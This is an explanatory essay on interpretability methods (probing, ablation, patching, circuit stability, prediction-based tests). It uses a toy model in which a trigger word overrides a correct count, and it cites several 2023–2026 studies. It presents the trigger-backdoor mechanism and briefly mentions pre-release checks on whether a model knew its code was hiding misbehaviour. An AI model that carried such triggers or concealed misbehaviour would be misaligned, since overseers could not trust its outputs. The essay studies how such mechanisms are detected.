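The assumptions behind probing, ablation and failure-focused analysis are easiest to see in a model small enough to write down. Suppose a model stores a count $s$ in two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

$$y = a + u, \qquad u = t\,(8 - a).$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger, such as a repeated word, and 0 otherwise. The model outputs the correct count when $t = 0$ and always outputs 8 when $t = 1$. The table shows the results for a list of ten items.

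| Change to the model | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Set $a$ to 0 but hold $u$ at its old value | 0 | −2 |
| Set $u$ to 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy $u$ from the other run | 8 | 10 |

A probe reads the count from both $a$ and $b$, with or without the trigger. It correctly shows that the count isn't missing, but it doesn't show that $b$ is useless.

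Ablation correctly shows that $b$ is useless. But on failed runs it makes $a$ look useless too, because $u$ changes by exactly enough to keep the answer at 8. (In the dose account of self-repair, $u$ would be a counterweight with a slope of −1.) Ablating $a$ while holding $u$ fixed shows what $a$ contributes.

The clearest result comes from comparing the two runs, which differ only in $t$ and $u$. Copying $u$ from each run into the other repairs one answer and breaks the other. The model uses the count but then overrides it. Small changes to the model can make each of the three methods misleading.

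#### What probing assumes

Probing assumes that the model itself represents the property the researcher chose. In the example with lists of "apple"s, $a$ and $b$ might hold the length of the list instead, and a probe trained only on lists of one repeated word couldn't distinguish the two.

A linear probe also assumes that the model stores the property linearly. Suppose the model stores $s$ on some prompts and $-s$ on others, depending on an irrelevant detail, and later takes the absolute value. If the two signs are equally common at every count, a linear probe can do no better than guess the average count, even though the answer depends entirely on the stored number. Harding accepts linearity only as an assumption that evidence could overturn, and Geiger and colleagues consider it too restrictive as a general rule.

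#### What ablation assumes

Testing parts one at a time assumes their effects are separable. If the model used the larger of $a$ and $b$ instead of always using $a$, setting either one to 0 would change nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Probing has a related problem, since a researcher who deletes the first probe's direction can often still train a new probe to detect the same property.

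Ablation also assumes that the replacement is neutral. Setting $u$ to 0 works in the toy model only because 0 is the normal value of $u$. Suppose a researcher instead replaces $u$ with its average over triggered lists, which is −2 if those lists have ten items on average. On a list of ten, the model still answers 8, so $u$ appears not to cause the failure. On a list of 12, the answer changes from 8 to 10, which is still wrong. Using the average over untriggered lists would have corrected both answers.

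#### What failure-focused analysis assumes

Comparing a failure with a success assumes that the two runs differ only in the relevant respect. In the toy model, the trigger is present in both a list of eight "apple"s and a list of ten, and the model gives its fixed answer, 8, to both. Because that answer happens to be correct for the shorter list, comparing the two runs would suggest that the model fails on longer lists, and the trigger would be missed. Llama-3.2-1B also answers "8" to both lists, so the same comparison could mislead a researcher there too.

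The method also assumes that we can learn how a component normally works from its failures. Suppose $a$ holds $s - 1$, and $u$ normally adds the missing 1 but changes the answer to 8 when the trigger is present. $u$ looks like a fault if we see only the failures, but removing it would make every normal answer too low by 1.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even a successful patch can mislead if it changes only one direction in the activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

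To show this, we add a number $d$ to the toy model. Let $d$ be 0 on all ordinary prompts, and let the output be $a + u + 2d$. The output depends on $d$, which is constant on ordinary prompts, while $b$ still holds the count but is not used anywhere. Now consider two untriggered lists, one with 10 items and one with 12, so that $(b, d)$ is $(10, 0)$ for the first and $(12, 0)$ for the second.

A researcher patches the diagonal direction, which weights $b$ and $d$ equally, from the second run into the first. This changes $(10, 0)$ to $(11, 1)$. Because $d$ is now 1, the output rises from 10 to 12, as if the patch had copied the count. But the model's answer doesn't normally depend on $b$ or $d$, and copying either one alone doesn't change it.

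Copying both numbers whole also changes nothing, since it gives $(12, 0)$. The problem therefore mainly affects patches to selected directions, not patches that copy a component's entire output. It is especially likely when researchers train a direction to make the patch succeed, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years, because training can produce the diagonal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The reply makes it harder to say which patches are illusory, but the toy example still shows that a patch can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Researchers can look for this by splitting the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that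 doesn't, then checking whether the first part varies across ordinary prompts.

### More than one explanation may fit

The toy model's output can also be written as

$$y = (1 - t)\,a + 8t.$$

A model built this way gives the same answer as the original model to every prompt, but it works differently. Its trigger blocks the count and separately supplies an 8. Removing the supplied 8 from a failed run gives 0, whereas removing $u$ from the original model gives 10, because the original overrides the count rather than blocking it. Prompting can't distinguish the two models, so the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning is too strong.

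Interventions also leave some ambiguities unresolved. If two properties are so closely correlated that researchers can't change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the model represents. Researchers should first look for prompts that separate the two, such as lists with a "banana". Other explanations can all be true because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a sorting algorithm comparison by comparison, then pass by pass, and then only by its sorted result.

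#### Circuits that change with the examples

A more practical worry is that different prompts may lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which just paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found.

In their study of data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues tested how well IOI circuits transfer between types of sentence. One search method, which kept 5% of GPT-2's edges, found a circuit on ordinary two-person sentences that had a faithfulness of −0.62 on three-person sentences. But the circuit scored only 0.07 on ordinary two-person sentences, so it was poor to begin with and the result is weak evidence about transfer.

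Anani and colleagues make circuits more stable by voting. They delete a random part of the examples, search for a circuit, and repeat this with many different deletions. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the resulting circuits.

This gives a guarantee. Suppose each example has a probability $p$ of being deleted, and someone changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all the changed examples, and the search then gives the same result as before. A component's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. It keeps a majority as long as

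$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings they used for image models, this holds for $r = 1$ but not for $r = 2$, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and in some experiments the guarantee reached 59 changes. Paraphrasing every prompt changes every example, so it would usually fall outside the guarantee.

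The voting also made circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best circuits from EAP-IG and from voting were both 100% accurate, but the EAP-IG circuit kept 30% of the edges and the voting circuit kept 12.9%.

A stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful. On a harder version of IOI with unfamiliar prompts, GPT-2 small answered 79% of prompts correctly and the certified circuit answered 91% correctly. The circuit must therefore have been right on more than half of the prompts that the model got wrong, which makes it a poor explanation of those errors.

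### Prediction as a test

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it if it is wrong. Some explanation methods do badly on such a check, because their output stays the same when researchers randomise the model's weights. A better check is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do under new conditions, and then test the prediction.

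In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to thousands of unexpected behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags anything odd. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the frequency of the behaviour. In one case, a Gemma model made an error in a random-number function, apparently because of misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

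The researchers then asked another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions across two target models and three families of predictor.

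Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour. Probes have much the same difficulty identifying causes. The agents in the study could only read activations, so the result doesn't count against patching or ablation, which the study didn't test.

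The comparison may also be an unusually hard test of the tools, because most of the behaviours were simple and more sophisticated ones might have clearer internal representations. Anthropic uses similar tools when it assesses its models before release, often to judge what a model believed, such as whether it knew its code was hiding misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable for this, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

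They also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had included no such hints. A yes-or-no prediction does not describe a mechanism, so a model can predict its behaviour well without explaining it.

A wrong prediction can refute an explanation, but a correct one supports it only if competing explanations predict something different. Both versions of the toy model predict that removing the trigger from the prompt will correct the answer, so editing the prompt can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for removing the term that the trigger adds, which a researcher has to do inside the network.
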